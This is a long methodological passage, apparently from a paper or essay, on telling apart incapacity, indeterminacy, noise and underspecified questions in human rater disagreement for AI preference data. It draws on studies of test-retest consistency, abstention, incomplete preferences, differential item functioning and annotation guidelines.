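What a test shows depends as much on which explanations the developer considers as on how strong the help is. Suppose the developer adds underspecification as a third possibility, gives each possibility a prior of one third, and assumes that a split caused by different readings of the question would persist after a medical briefing with probability 0.9. If the split persists after the full briefing, incapacity has a probability of 0.14, while indeterminacy and underspecification each have a probability of 0.43, so the developer has as much reason to suspect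 the wording of its question as to suspect indeterminacy.

A medical briefing also cannot test the realist's suggestion that one group gives safety the wrong weight. A disagreement caused by that error would survive the briefing just as often as one with no right answer, so the result does not change the developer's initial odds between the two explanations, however often it repeats the test. The search for shortcomings that cognitive command calls for has the same problem.

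### Measuring the strength of the help

The developer can get the estimate of 0.3 or 0.8 by mixing in *control items*, which are questions with known answers. Here, each item might be a pair of answers about elderly care, one of which contains a medical error planted by a specialist. Suppose 40 such pairs divide the raters about as evenly as the real question does. Each pair has a right verdict, so these splits must come from the raters' inability to judge. If 12 of the 40 pairs still divide the raters after the briefing, the estimate is 12/40 = 0.3. If 32 do, it is 0.8.

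A test of 40 items gives only a rough estimate. If 12 items remain split, the true rate of split items could plausibly be between 18% and 45%, so the probability of indeterminacy in the first calculation could be between 0.67 and 0.83.

The controls must also be about as hard as the real question, or they will overstate how well the help works. For example, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a bank of 210 short answers to 15 science questions for testing AI judges, built so that the right verdict on every element of every answer is known. On an earlier, easier version, scores from judges in the same family of models had correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 with the correct scores, which left no errors to study. On the harder version, the judge got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong.

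Raters must get the same kind of help on the controls as on the real question. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), AI judges distinguished known-correct from known-wrong answers far more clearly when they could see the correct answer. If a briefing gives away the planted errors, raters will do well on the controls, but nobody can write the equivalent briefing for the daughter's decision.

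Control items cannot supply the other number in the calculation, the 0.9, because that would take a set of value questions known to have no right answer, and philosophers don't agree on a single example. Questions of taste, such as whether rhubarb is pleasant, could stand in, but people may hold their views about a parent's care more or less firmly than their views about food. Control items also cannot measure skill at weighing safety against a person's wishes, because a question that tested this skill would have no agreed answer. A developer can still write easy controls, such as an answer that advises the daughter to move her mother in order to sell the house, and these will catch raters who are not paying attention.

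### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

A larger experiment would not remove the need for assumptions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer can work out what a person wants from what she does. They describe the person with a reward function R, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a planner p, which contains all her reasoning, biases and mistakes. The planner turns those values into her behaviour, π, so p(R) = π.

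Their first theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner p produces π from R. To prove this, they let p be the planner that ignores R and always outputs π. So any set of values is compatible with anything a person does, if we assume she makes the mistakes that would lead from those values to that behaviour.

Consider a rater who chooses B both before and after the briefing. At least three descriptions fit her perfectly:

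- She has no preferences and is simply disposed to choose B.
- She values exactly the choices she makes, and she always gets what she wants.
- She values the opposite of everything she chooses, and she always does what she least wants.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out these absurd descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. By that measure, the absurd descriptions are among the simplest, because anyone who has the behaviour can build them with very little extra code. Reversing both the values and the planner in any sensible description also gives another that is about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the sensible description is longer than the shortest ones, because it has to specify many particular biases, including why irrelevant numbers seem to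 affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including how she would answer with and without help. The observer still lacks a *normative assumption*, a belief about which values are likely or what counts as roughly rational. One example is that a rater who switches to A on learning about delirium was mistaken before. This is hard to doubt, but it doesn't follow from the votes, which fit equally well with a briefing that changed her tastes. Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. They note that people constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes and often agree, which suggests that people share such assumptions.

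The results that look more hopeful also rest on assumptions of this kind. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers can potentially identify what people want if they can run experiments that change people's environment. Biechy and colleagues prove something similar for a specific model. An observer who sees only a person's choices cannot always tell whether she is biased. If an option succeeds 80% of the time but she registers only half of its successes, she will act exactly like an unbiased person whose option succeeds 40% of the time. Observing more of her choices will not reveal the bias.

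The observer can expose confirmation bias by making a person's favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person gives the option up, while a biased one explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. This test doesn't work on the person who overlooks half of her successes, because she sees failures as clearly as anyone. Biechy and colleagues get their positive result by specifying in advance how people learn and what form the bias takes. A developer choosing how to help its raters has to make a similar guess about what is wrong with them.

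Ordinary preference training with the Bradley-Terry model also assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that the more clearly one option is better, the more often they choose it. From a 12–8 vote, the model infers that B's score exceeds A's by ln(12/8), or about 0.41, in both versions of the care-home example. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows why such assumptions are tempting. It finds that, in general, the behaviour of people who are still learning to act well reveals only which action they prefer in each situation. Assuming noisy rationality makes it possible to bound the error in their estimated preferences, but a learner would have to know the exact value of every action to fit the assumption perfectly.

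Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, take a different route and model what the evaluator believes. A developer who knew what the raters of the robotic hand believed they saw could credit their praise to grasping. In the model, an evaluator scores an output by adding up the features she believes it has, each multiplied by how much she values it. One of their examples involves four blocks of computer code. This is what the evaluator believes about them:

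| | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Block 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Block 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Block 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Block 4 contains a security vulnerability, but she has missed it. Suppose she values the four features at −5, −2, 1 and 3. Her scores for the blocks are then 1, 4, 0 and 3. The scores would be the same if she valued vulnerabilities at +5, because she never believed she was looking at one. A developer could therefore infer from her feedback that she likes insecure code.

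Lang and Forré call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*. It consists of every change to the evaluator's values that would alter the true worth of some output without altering any of her feedback. In symbols, it is Λ(ker(E) ∩ V), where V is the set of values she might have, E turns values into the feedback she would give, ker(E) contains the changes that E maps to zero, and Λ turns values into the true worth of each output. The ambiguity disappears if the things she believes she sees are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can really occur. In the example, adding one block with a vulnerability she notices is enough. She would score it −2 if she dislikes vulnerabilities and 8 if she likes them, so the developer can learn her values from the score even though she still misses the flaw in block 4.

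For the care-home raters, this means including some answers with medical errors that they can recognise. The developer could use their scores to estimate how much they object to false medical claims, then apply that to the claim about delirium that they missed. But the method needs an accurate account of what the raters believe. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify this precisely, but they prove that a broader model can replace the true one if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model, prompted or trained to understand things as a human evaluator would. They call this preliminary and have not tested it.

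The theory also concerns one evaluator's values at a time. A developer who applied it to the 12 and the 8 separately might learn that one group gives safety twice as much weight as the other, but would need a moral argument to say which weight is right.

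## Asking the same rater again, in other words, or with leave to abstain

Two very different groups of raters could have produced the 12–8 vote on the care-home answers. In one group, twelve people always choose B, the answer that recommends moving the mother, and eight always choose A. In the other, nobody has a fixed view and each rater chooses B 60% of the time. We can't distinguish these groups from one round of voting, but we can if the same raters vote again.

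### The arithmetic of a repeat

If raters belong to fixed camps, each rater's second answer matches her first. A rater without a fixed view who picks B 60% of the time gives B twice with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and A twice with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so her answers match 52% of the time. Two different raters from the same large population agree 52% of the time whether or not raters have fixed views, so inter-rater agreement can't distinguish the two cases.

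Most real groups lie somewhere in between. Suppose each rater has her own probability p of choosing B. Then

share of repeated answers that match = agreement between different raters + 2 × the variance of p

If everyone leans the same way, the variance is 0 and the share is 52%. If raters fall into fixed camps, the variance is 0.24 and the share is 100%. The gap between the two rates measures the size of lasting differences between raters.

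Abercrombie and colleagues had crowdworkers label the same items again after two weeks. When the task was to mark text as offensive or not, two different workers disagreed 31.7% of the time, and a single worker changed her own label 25.6% of the time. Subtracting the second rate from the first suggests that lasting differences between people account for only about a fifth of the disagreement between workers. The researchers had picked items that split earlier raters, so these rates may not hold for ordinary data.

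Every worker's match rate fell between 67.5% and 81.5%, so a few careless workers did not cause the instability. It also appeared outside social questions. Workers repeated 72.6% of their labels when deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and 69.2% when judging whether a text is positive or negative. By contrast, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* attributes the disagreement in its case study mainly to stable tendencies of individual raters, with some pairs of raters consistently agreeing and others consistently diverging. A developer would have to measure how much each source contributes to disagreement on each task.

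Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves. Most of these either didn't report the interval between the two askings or repeated the items in the same session, when raters may remember what they said. Two varied the interval and found that consistency fell as it grew. Long intervals are also a problem, because some raters will have changed their minds for good reasons.

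A match rate also doesn't show which raters are inconsistent. Suppose 76% of repeated answers match. Half the raters could have a fixed view while the other half choose B 60% of the time, or every rater could have a view but answer against it by mistake 14% of the time. Asking four times would hardly help distinguish these explanations, because raters would give the same verdict all four times in 58% of cases under the first and 55% under the second.

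Repeating a question also cannot distinguish a rater who is unable to judge from one who has no verdict to give. Suppose one rater senses that something is wrong with the medical passage but does not know enough to say what, while another is a specialist who fully understands it but can't rank the mother's safety against her wishes. If both choose at random, each will match her own earlier answer half the time. A rater who always gives the same answer may have a conviction or a lasting blind spot, and repeating the question can't show which.

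*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses repeated questions to correct the test scores of classifiers that flag things like toxic comments and misinformation. It defines a rater's *primary label* as the one she would give most often if she labelled the same item many times. It estimates how often recorded labels differ from primary labels by using questions that many datasets include twice as attention checks. If there are two possible labels and a recorded label differs from the primary one with probability e, repeated answers match with probability (1 − e)² + e². The offensive-language workers' match rate of 74.4% would give an e of about 15%.

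Gordon and colleagues then compare the classifier's decision with each rater's estimated primary label instead of the majority label. For a popular toxicity task, developers had reported scores of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With this comparison, even a classifier that predicted every majority label correctly would score 0.73. Scores for classic tasks such as recognising objects barely changed.

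So plenty of disagreement about toxicity remained after Gordon and colleagues removed the estimated noise. They think much of this disagreement is irreducible because society is divided on questions such as what counts as harassment. That may be true, but their method can't confirm it, because if a rater makes the same mistake every time, the method treats that mistake as her primary label. It also assigns a primary label to a rater who picks "toxic" 51% of the time for no particular reason.

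### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers have long faced this problem. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. Many seemed to have no opinion to measure, and Converse called their answers *non-attitudes*. Later researchers suggested that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Well-informed people also give them on questions they have never considered.

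The psychologist Paul Slovic described a less extreme case in 1995. People often build a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. These *constructed preferences* depend on the form of the question. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. They may also choose one option but score another higher on a numerical scale.

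A constructed preference still carries some information. If a rater prefers A in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues think it is defensible to treat this as a weak preference for A in training. They object to doing the same when answers have no preference behind them or change with features a model should not learn, such as surface wording or the order of the options.

To see how common such answers are, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. People score chatbots' replies during conversations in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms, both on scales of about 100 points. The researchers called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

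Both figures include score differences that may not be rater errors. In PRISM, the replies were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. In the other 71, the rater may have scored the replies differently because their quality differed. An appendix that uses the same similarity threshold but a pool of 43,933 pairs puts the PRISM rate at 54.9%, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs one counts. The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people, and four of the seven differ in ways that ought to affect the score. In one of these four, the first prompt is about how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and the second is about teenagers aged 14 to 16.

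### The 44 repeated items

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 PRISM cases in which the same person's scores differed by 15 to 90 points even though the prompt, reply and model were identical. They sorted the cases into non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artefacts (such as misreading the task), and genuine preferences that had not yet settled.

| Content of the exchange | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artefact | Genuine but unsettled |
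|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and the like | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual question | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matter of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethical or political | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Request to produce something | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which the researchers classed as a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed this as a constructed preference, because the reply can seem either balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt, and had probably not read it properly the first time.

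These examples show that some raters give the same exchange very different scores. But every case in the table was chosen because its scores were inconsistent, so finding only one genuine preference among the 44 doesn't show how many raters hold genuine preferences. The classes also depended partly on content, because the researchers called an answer a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible preference about the exchange. They acknowledge that content distinguishes a non-attitude from a constructed preference. The finding that all 18 greetings produced non-attitudes therefore follows partly from how they defined the classes.

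Some cases also have other explanations. One person rated an accurate answer about whether you can bury a geocache (a container hidden for other people to find) at 89 points and then at 15. The researchers counted this as a non-attitude, since nothing was wrong with the answer. But a rater might do the same out of evaluative incapacity, if they knew nothing about geocaching and could only guess whether the answer was right.

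### The reworded harm prompts

Three of the seven PluriHarms pairs contained the same request in different words. Of 281 pairs of scores for these requests, 70.8% differed by no more than 15 points, 12.5% by 16 to 30, and 16.7% by more than 30. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the largest differences as signs of constructed preferences.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
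|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

On the reactor prompts, the second wording lowered the average rating by about 15 points, so raters tended to move in the same direction. On the app prompts, more than a fifth of raters changed their ratings by over 30 points, but the changes cancelled out in the average. The rewording may have affected these raters in opposite ways, or they may have been unreliable and would have changed their ratings as much if they had seen the first prompt twice. To separate these explanations, a developer has to repeat some items in their original wording and compare the changes. PluriHarms raters never saw an identical prompt twice, so the dataset doesn't allow this comparison.

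The reactor result may have more to do with knowledge than with values. One rater gave the first wording, which mentions ignoring alarms, 100 and the second 0. The second is about maximising power by adjusting boron levels with the automatic shutdown suppressed, which might sound like ordinary engineering to someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor. If so, a sentence of explanation would bring the two scores together. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that raters may lack the expertise to judge such technical prompts.

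For the other four pairs, they decided in advance which prompt was more harmful. In 7.9% of cases, the rater scored the other prompt as more harmful by more than 15 points. They interpret these reversals as likely non-attitudes, but only one researcher made the advance judgments, and a rater with unusual values could also produce a reversal.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing the most inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In a simulation described in an appendix, which used samples of five raters, the verdict flipped on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of raters could vote, and on 11 when only the less consistent half could. The more consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average.

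The measure of inconsistency behind these results uses a rater's scores for different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, rather than repeated items. It divides the variance of those scores by the variance expected from grouping her prompts at random, and a low ratio counts as consistent. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who gives 20 to a request for safety advice and 95 to a request for methods will look less consistent than one who scores every prompt about self-harm at 95, although the first may be reading more carefully. Filtering by this measure could remove some of the best raters, and it might favour people who treat everything on a worrying theme as harmful.

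Dropping half the raters at random would also flip some close votes, so the 18.6% flip rate can't be attributed to inconsistency without that comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering improves reward models. They tried to predict inconsistency from raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits and found almost no relationship, so a developer can't use those traits to screen for it when hiring.

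Real repeats are cheap by comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. On a $5,000 project, a 5% repeat rate would add $250. They think 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one rater's consistency, which seems optimistic. If a rater matches herself on 15 of 20 items, her true rate could plausibly range from 53% to 89%, so she might be guessing nearly all the time. Repeats on this scale are better for assessing a whole batch of data than for deciding which raters to dismiss.

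### Letting raters decline to choose

A developer can also let raters withhold a verdict. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of young dependents. Sixty people had to choose a patient in each of 15 questions. Another 62 could also choose to flip a coin. The table totals their votes, with "majority patient" meaning the more popular patient in each question.

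| | Majority patient | Minority patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | not offered |
| Could flip a coin | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

Splitting the coin-flippers' votes evenly, as if they had no leaning, would give the majority patient 77% of the votes. Ignoring the coin-flippers, as if they leaned like everyone else, would give 89%. The group that had to choose gave the majority patient 83%, and the researchers' tests rejected both assumptions. If the two groups held similar views, people who would have flipped a coin must have chosen the majority patient about 71% of the time when they had no such option, so they had a leaning but didn't want it to decide who got the kidney.

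People who are forced to choose can agree almost unanimously even when most would rather not choose. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most people who could flip a coin preferred to do so. In preference data, the forced choices would make this look like an easy question with a clear right answer.

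People decline to choose for various reasons. In a second experiment, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models to each person's answers, including the following:

- The two patients seem too similar.
- Both patients seem deserving, or neither does.
- Neither patient is better in every respect, so the considerations conflict.

No model won clearly. Among the 106 people who ever chose the coin, the similarity model fit best for 27%, the model based on two deserving patients for 21%, and the conflict model for nobody. This is only weak evidence against philosophers who think that such options are hard to compare, because the conflict model was crude. It assumed that a person hesitates unless one patient is sufficiently better on age, drinking and dependents all at once. The researchers also had only 20 answers from each person to fit the model to.

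Someone who chooses a coin flip may also be giving a definite moral answer, that two patients with similar claims deserve an equal chance. Others may just not want the responsibility. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) separates indifference, where either choice would do, from conflict, where the choice matters a great deal and the person can't settle it. It draws on interviews in which 20 people talked through three kidney decisions, and 18 of them showed signs of indecision at least once. One case set a patient who would live ten more years and had one dependent against a patient who would live twenty more years and had none.

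An AI judge may not reproduce this hesitation. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models the coin-flip option and found that they used it much less than people did, even when the researchers reworded it to say that both patients, or neither, deserved the kidney. Those models are now old, but the result is a reason to check whether an AI judge abstains before replacing human raters with it.

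For the care-home question, a developer could offer three ways to abstain: "either answer is fine", "I understand both and can't rank them", and "I don't know enough to judge". These options would help with raters who recognise their own ignorance, but not with someone who has never heard of delirium and is confident that B is right.

### When a small bonus doesn't settle the choice

Economists have tried to detect missing preferences without relying on self-reports. They usually assume that preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent. Danan (2005) explains in *Dissertation Abstract* that this assumption lets an observer infer preferences directly from choices. Without it, a person who picks A may prefer A, or may have picked it only because they had to pick something.

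Adding a small amount of money to one of two options can help distinguish indifference from a missing preference, which turns the small-improvement argument into an experiment. Someone who is indifferent between the options should take the one with the bonus, but someone who can't rank them may still be unable to choose.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, reversed the incentive by charging participants a small amount to postpone a choice between lotteries. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, since either option would suit her. Danan and Ziegelmeyer conclude that preferences are "significantly incomplete". They assume that people pay to wait because they can't rank the options, but people might also expect to learn something in the meantime, or just like keeping their options open.

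Another approach lets people hand the choice to a random device. Suppose you compare a gamble whose odds you don't know with a series of gambles whose stated odds steadily improve. If your preferences are complete, you should be indifferent at about one point in the series, so indifference is a poor explanation if you prefer to let the device choose at many points. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) found that about half of its participants fitted a model of incomplete preferences, in which, roughly, a person prefers one gamble only if it does better under every estimate of the odds that she takes seriously. Mistakes in choosing did not explain the pattern. However, some people who do have a preference may still randomise because they like spreading their risk.

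Incomplete preferences may also help explain why people fail repeat tests. *Indecisiveness* (Qiu, 2019) models people who lack a complete ranking and try to complete it when they have to choose. Qiu suggests this could account for the probabilities with which people pick each option. A rater who fills the gap differently each time would then look inconsistent, even if she is paying attention and understands the question.

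These tests depend on other assumptions about rationality. The bonus test assumes that preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z, with similar rules for indifference. If a person's preferences are circular, she might refuse the improved option even though she can rank every pair. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds signs of incompleteness and intransitivity together in its data, and notes that nobody has yet tested a model of choice under uncertainty that allows for both.

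A developer could try the bonus test on raters who decline to choose between A and B by showing them A+, the copy of A with a home-care service's phone number added. A rater who now picks A+ probably thought A and B were about equally good. One who still declines may be unable to rank them, or may think a phone number is too trivial to count. The developer could make ignorance a less likely explanation by running the test only on raters who had caught planted errors about delirium in other answers. If such a rater still declined, that would be fairly good evidence that she has no settled preference, but there could be a right answer she has not worked out.

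## When raters are answering different questions

Suppose the 12 raters who favoured moving the mother took "better" to mean "safer to follow", while the 8 who favoured keeping her at home took it to mean "kinder". Each group may be right about the question it answered. The 20 raters have not yet all answered the same question, so their split is not evidence that they disagree about values.

Such a split can persist after raters are asked again and given a medical briefing, as a real difference in values would. An underspecified question can also make raters seem unable to judge. A rater who interprets it differently each time will change her verdicts, as a hurried or ignorant rater might. If the developer then clarifies the question, the split may shrink, just as it would if the raters had learned something. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks alone can't detect the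 problem. They suggest comparing how groups of raters respond to particular items and asking raters how they interpret the criteria.

### Comparing raters who are otherwise alike

*Item Response Theory* (2021) defines *differential item functioning*, a term from test design, as people from different groups answering an item differently despite having the same level of the underlying trait. That trait is ability in an exam, and for ratings it could be generosity, meaning how readily someone calls an answer helpful.

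Suppose 100 counsellors and 100 technical-support workers judge whether a reply to the daughter is helpful. The reply comforts her but gives no practical advice. The developer sorts the raters by how often they called 30 other answers helpful:

| Called other answers helpful | Counsellors: helpful | Counsellors: not helpful | Support workers: helpful | Support workers: not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
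| Rarely | 24 | 36 | 4 | 16 |
| Sometimes | 12 | 8 | 7 | 13 |
| Often | 16 | 4 | 36 | 24 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 47 | 53 |

In every row, counsellors were much more likely to call the reply helpful (40% against 20% in the top row), but they were also stricter about answers in general. As a result, the totals are close enough for chance to explain the gap.

The *Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio* combines the rows. Each row contributes the number of counsellors who said "helpful" times the number of support workers who said "not helpful", divided by the number of raters in the row. The total is 4.8 + 3.9 + 4.8 = 13.5. Swapping the two answers gives 1.8 + 1.4 + 1.8 = 5.0, so the ratio is 13.5 / 5.0 = 2.7. The odds that a counsellor calls this reply helpful are therefore about 2.7 times the odds for an equally generous support worker.

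A ratio of 1 means no difference. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) gives the usual thresholds in educational testing as about 1.53 for a moderate difference and about 1.89 for a large one. At 1.53, if one group has a 50% chance of giving a particular answer, the other has about a 39% chance. With only 200 raters, the true ratio in the example could plausibly be between 1.3 and 5.5. A developer who checks hundreds of items will also find some large ratios by chance. To account for this, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), which applied the method to AI models, simulated 5,000 sets of answers with no real differences to see how large the ratios got.

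The method assumes that the other items work the same way for both groups. If counsellors take "helpful" to mean "comforting" throughout, their other 30 answers give a distorted measure of their generosity. The developer also has to guess which groups to compare, and people who read a word differently may not differ in anything the developer has recorded.

Even a reliable result doesn't show why the two groups differ. The counsellors may understand "helpful" differently from the support workers, or they may understand it the same way but believe that comfort does people more good. The developer can use the ratio to choose which items to ask raters about.

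*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used a related method to model individual raters. In its model, the log-odds of a rater choosing one point on a scale over the point below it are θ − δ − α − τ, where θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard the survey question is to endorse, α is how severe the rater is, and τ is the threshold for that point. A severe rater gives lower scores on every question, while a rater who understands one question differently will depart from the model mainly on that question.

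Sachdeva and Boudol compared nine AI models with the human raters whose answers had been used to calibrate the scale. The models ranked comments in much the same order (a correlation of 0.92), but seemed to need more extreme comments than the humans did before endorsing the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Raters can agree closely with each other while using a scale in a way its designers did not intend. The models agreed well on the violence question (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76), but the thresholds for the points on its scale were out of order, so a higher answer did not reliably mean a more hateful comment.

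### Asking raters what they meant

An interviewer can ask a rater to restate the question in her own words and explain her verdict. Since people may invent reasons afterwards, it helps to add test cases, such as an answer that is kind but unsafe and one that is safe but cold. An option that takes less work is to have raters record which guideline they applied to each item, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. Two raters who cite different rules for the same item have probably answered different questions.

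A developer can also break a broad question into narrower ones. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Black-Box Labels* for sentences from commercial documents. Experts had to decide whether each sentence appealed mainly to performance, to user experience and brand, to obligation and safety, or to none of these. Five AI models answered nine yes-or-no questions about each of 4,699 sentences.

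One of these questions asked about mandatory requirements. When at least one of the five models said yes, they split three to two 38% of the time. Rair and colleagues suggest that the question didn't specify whether "mandatory" meant legally, contractually or operationally required. A better definition could fix this, but it would not help with a sentence that praises a product as both fast and pleasant to use. Raters may agree on what such a sentence says and still label it differently, because they have no rule for choosing between the categories. Of the 1,951 sentences that fitted any category, 44.6% fitted at least two, although a single model's yes was enough to count as a fit.

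Five procurement experts labelled a sample of 500 items, including some repeats. They split most often between performance and user experience, where the models' answers had also overlapped most. Of the other two pairs of categories, the experts split more often on the pair where the models overlapped less, so the match between experts and models depends largely on one pair.

The same approach could work for the care-home answers. If all 20 raters agree on which answer is safer and which shows more respect for the mother's wishes, but still split on which is better, they may not know which quality the developer wants them to put first, or they may disagree about which matters more. The developer can find out which explanation is right by asking the raters what the daughter ought to do, all things considered.

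### Rewriting the instructions

If raters disagree because the instructions are unclear, better instructions should make them agree more. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, tracked whether this happened while they developed guidelines for finding arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. For example, someone who refuses a covid vaccine because she hopes to have children has left out the premise that vaccines cause infertility.

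Three students labelled four sets of 36 to 40 tweets about covid or immigration and met after each set to discuss them. Their agreement on whether a tweet contained any hidden part rose from an alpha of 0.018 in the first set to 0.454 in the third. Agreement began to improve when the students had to write out each premise and conclusion. It rose more sharply when Pastor and Oostdijk defined which hidden claims counted as controversial. That definition narrowed the range of acceptable readings, so some of the new agreement came from ruling answers out.

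This was not a controlled experiment, since each set contained different tweets, the students were gaining practice, and several changes overlapped. In the fourth set alpha fell to 0.310. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute the drop largely to one student whose work got worse in streaks, often near the end of a set. They left this student out of the final round.

In that round, five annotators used the finished guidelines, and alpha for the same yes-or-no question was 0.516 on the main batches. When they also had to say whether the hidden part was a premise or a conclusion, alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute most of this range to who the annotators were. That can't explain all of it, because alpha still varied from 0.324 to 0.544 across three batches labelled by the same three people.

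The written-out arguments also showed differences that were not visible in the labels. Two annotators agreed that an angry tweet about children's vaccines had a hidden part, but one reconstructed an argument about false data and the other an argument about political control. A developer who saw only the labels would have counted this as agreement.

In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) refined their guidelines first and treated the remaining disagreement as real. For each of seven datasets, all 10 annotators labelled about 50 items as a pilot. The researchers collected their questions, gave everyone the same answers and revised the guidelines. Five annotators then independently labelled each of 1,500 items. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, still ranged from 0.39 for a medical privacy task to 0.84 for sorting billing scenarios.

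This order of work is sensible. Ke and colleagues conclude that the remaining splits reflect "genuine task difficulty" rather than inconsistent readings of the rules, but a pilot of 50 items will miss ambiguities that appear only in rarer cases, and annotators don't ask about a rule they don't realize they have misunderstood. Difficulty could also mean that some annotators lacked the skill to judge. A developer could interview annotators about a sample of the remaining splits before treating them as differences in judgment.

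### Agreement by decree

The main objection to this test is that clear rules can produce agreement without showing why people disagreed. A rule that safety comes first could make the care-home votes almost unanimous even if the eight who put the mother's wishes first hadn't misunderstood anything and still held that view.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two aims that developers often mix up. *Descriptive* annotation collects raters' own views, while *prescriptive* annotation asks raters to apply one view that the guidelines set out. To show the difference, they had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

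| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition did not measurably improve agreement. Raters who received it disagreed about much the same posts as raters giving their personal views, so Röttger and colleagues think the raters with the definition relied on their own opinions. Many rating tasks supply little more than a short definition, so their developers may be collecting opinions while believing that raters are applying a rule.

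The rise from 0.20 to 0.78 does not show how much of the original disagreement came from different readings of "hateful". Raters given detailed guidelines answered a different question from raters giving their personal views, and may have privately disagreed just as much. To find out, a developer could ask the same raters whether a post breaks the rule and whether they personally think it is hateful. If they agree only about the rule, the guidelines have standardised the labels without resolving the disagreement about what is hateful.

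A new instruction can also decide the answer instead of clarifying the question. If the developer tells raters to judge what is best for the mother rather than for the daughter, they still have to work out what is best for her. If the developer tells them that safety outranks the mother's wishes, most of the answer is already decided. Defining "better" as "safer" has the same effect, even though it looks like a clarification. The developer can check for this by asking raters whether the new wording matches what they originally took the question to mean. If the eight say it leaves out what they cared about, the developer has overruled them.

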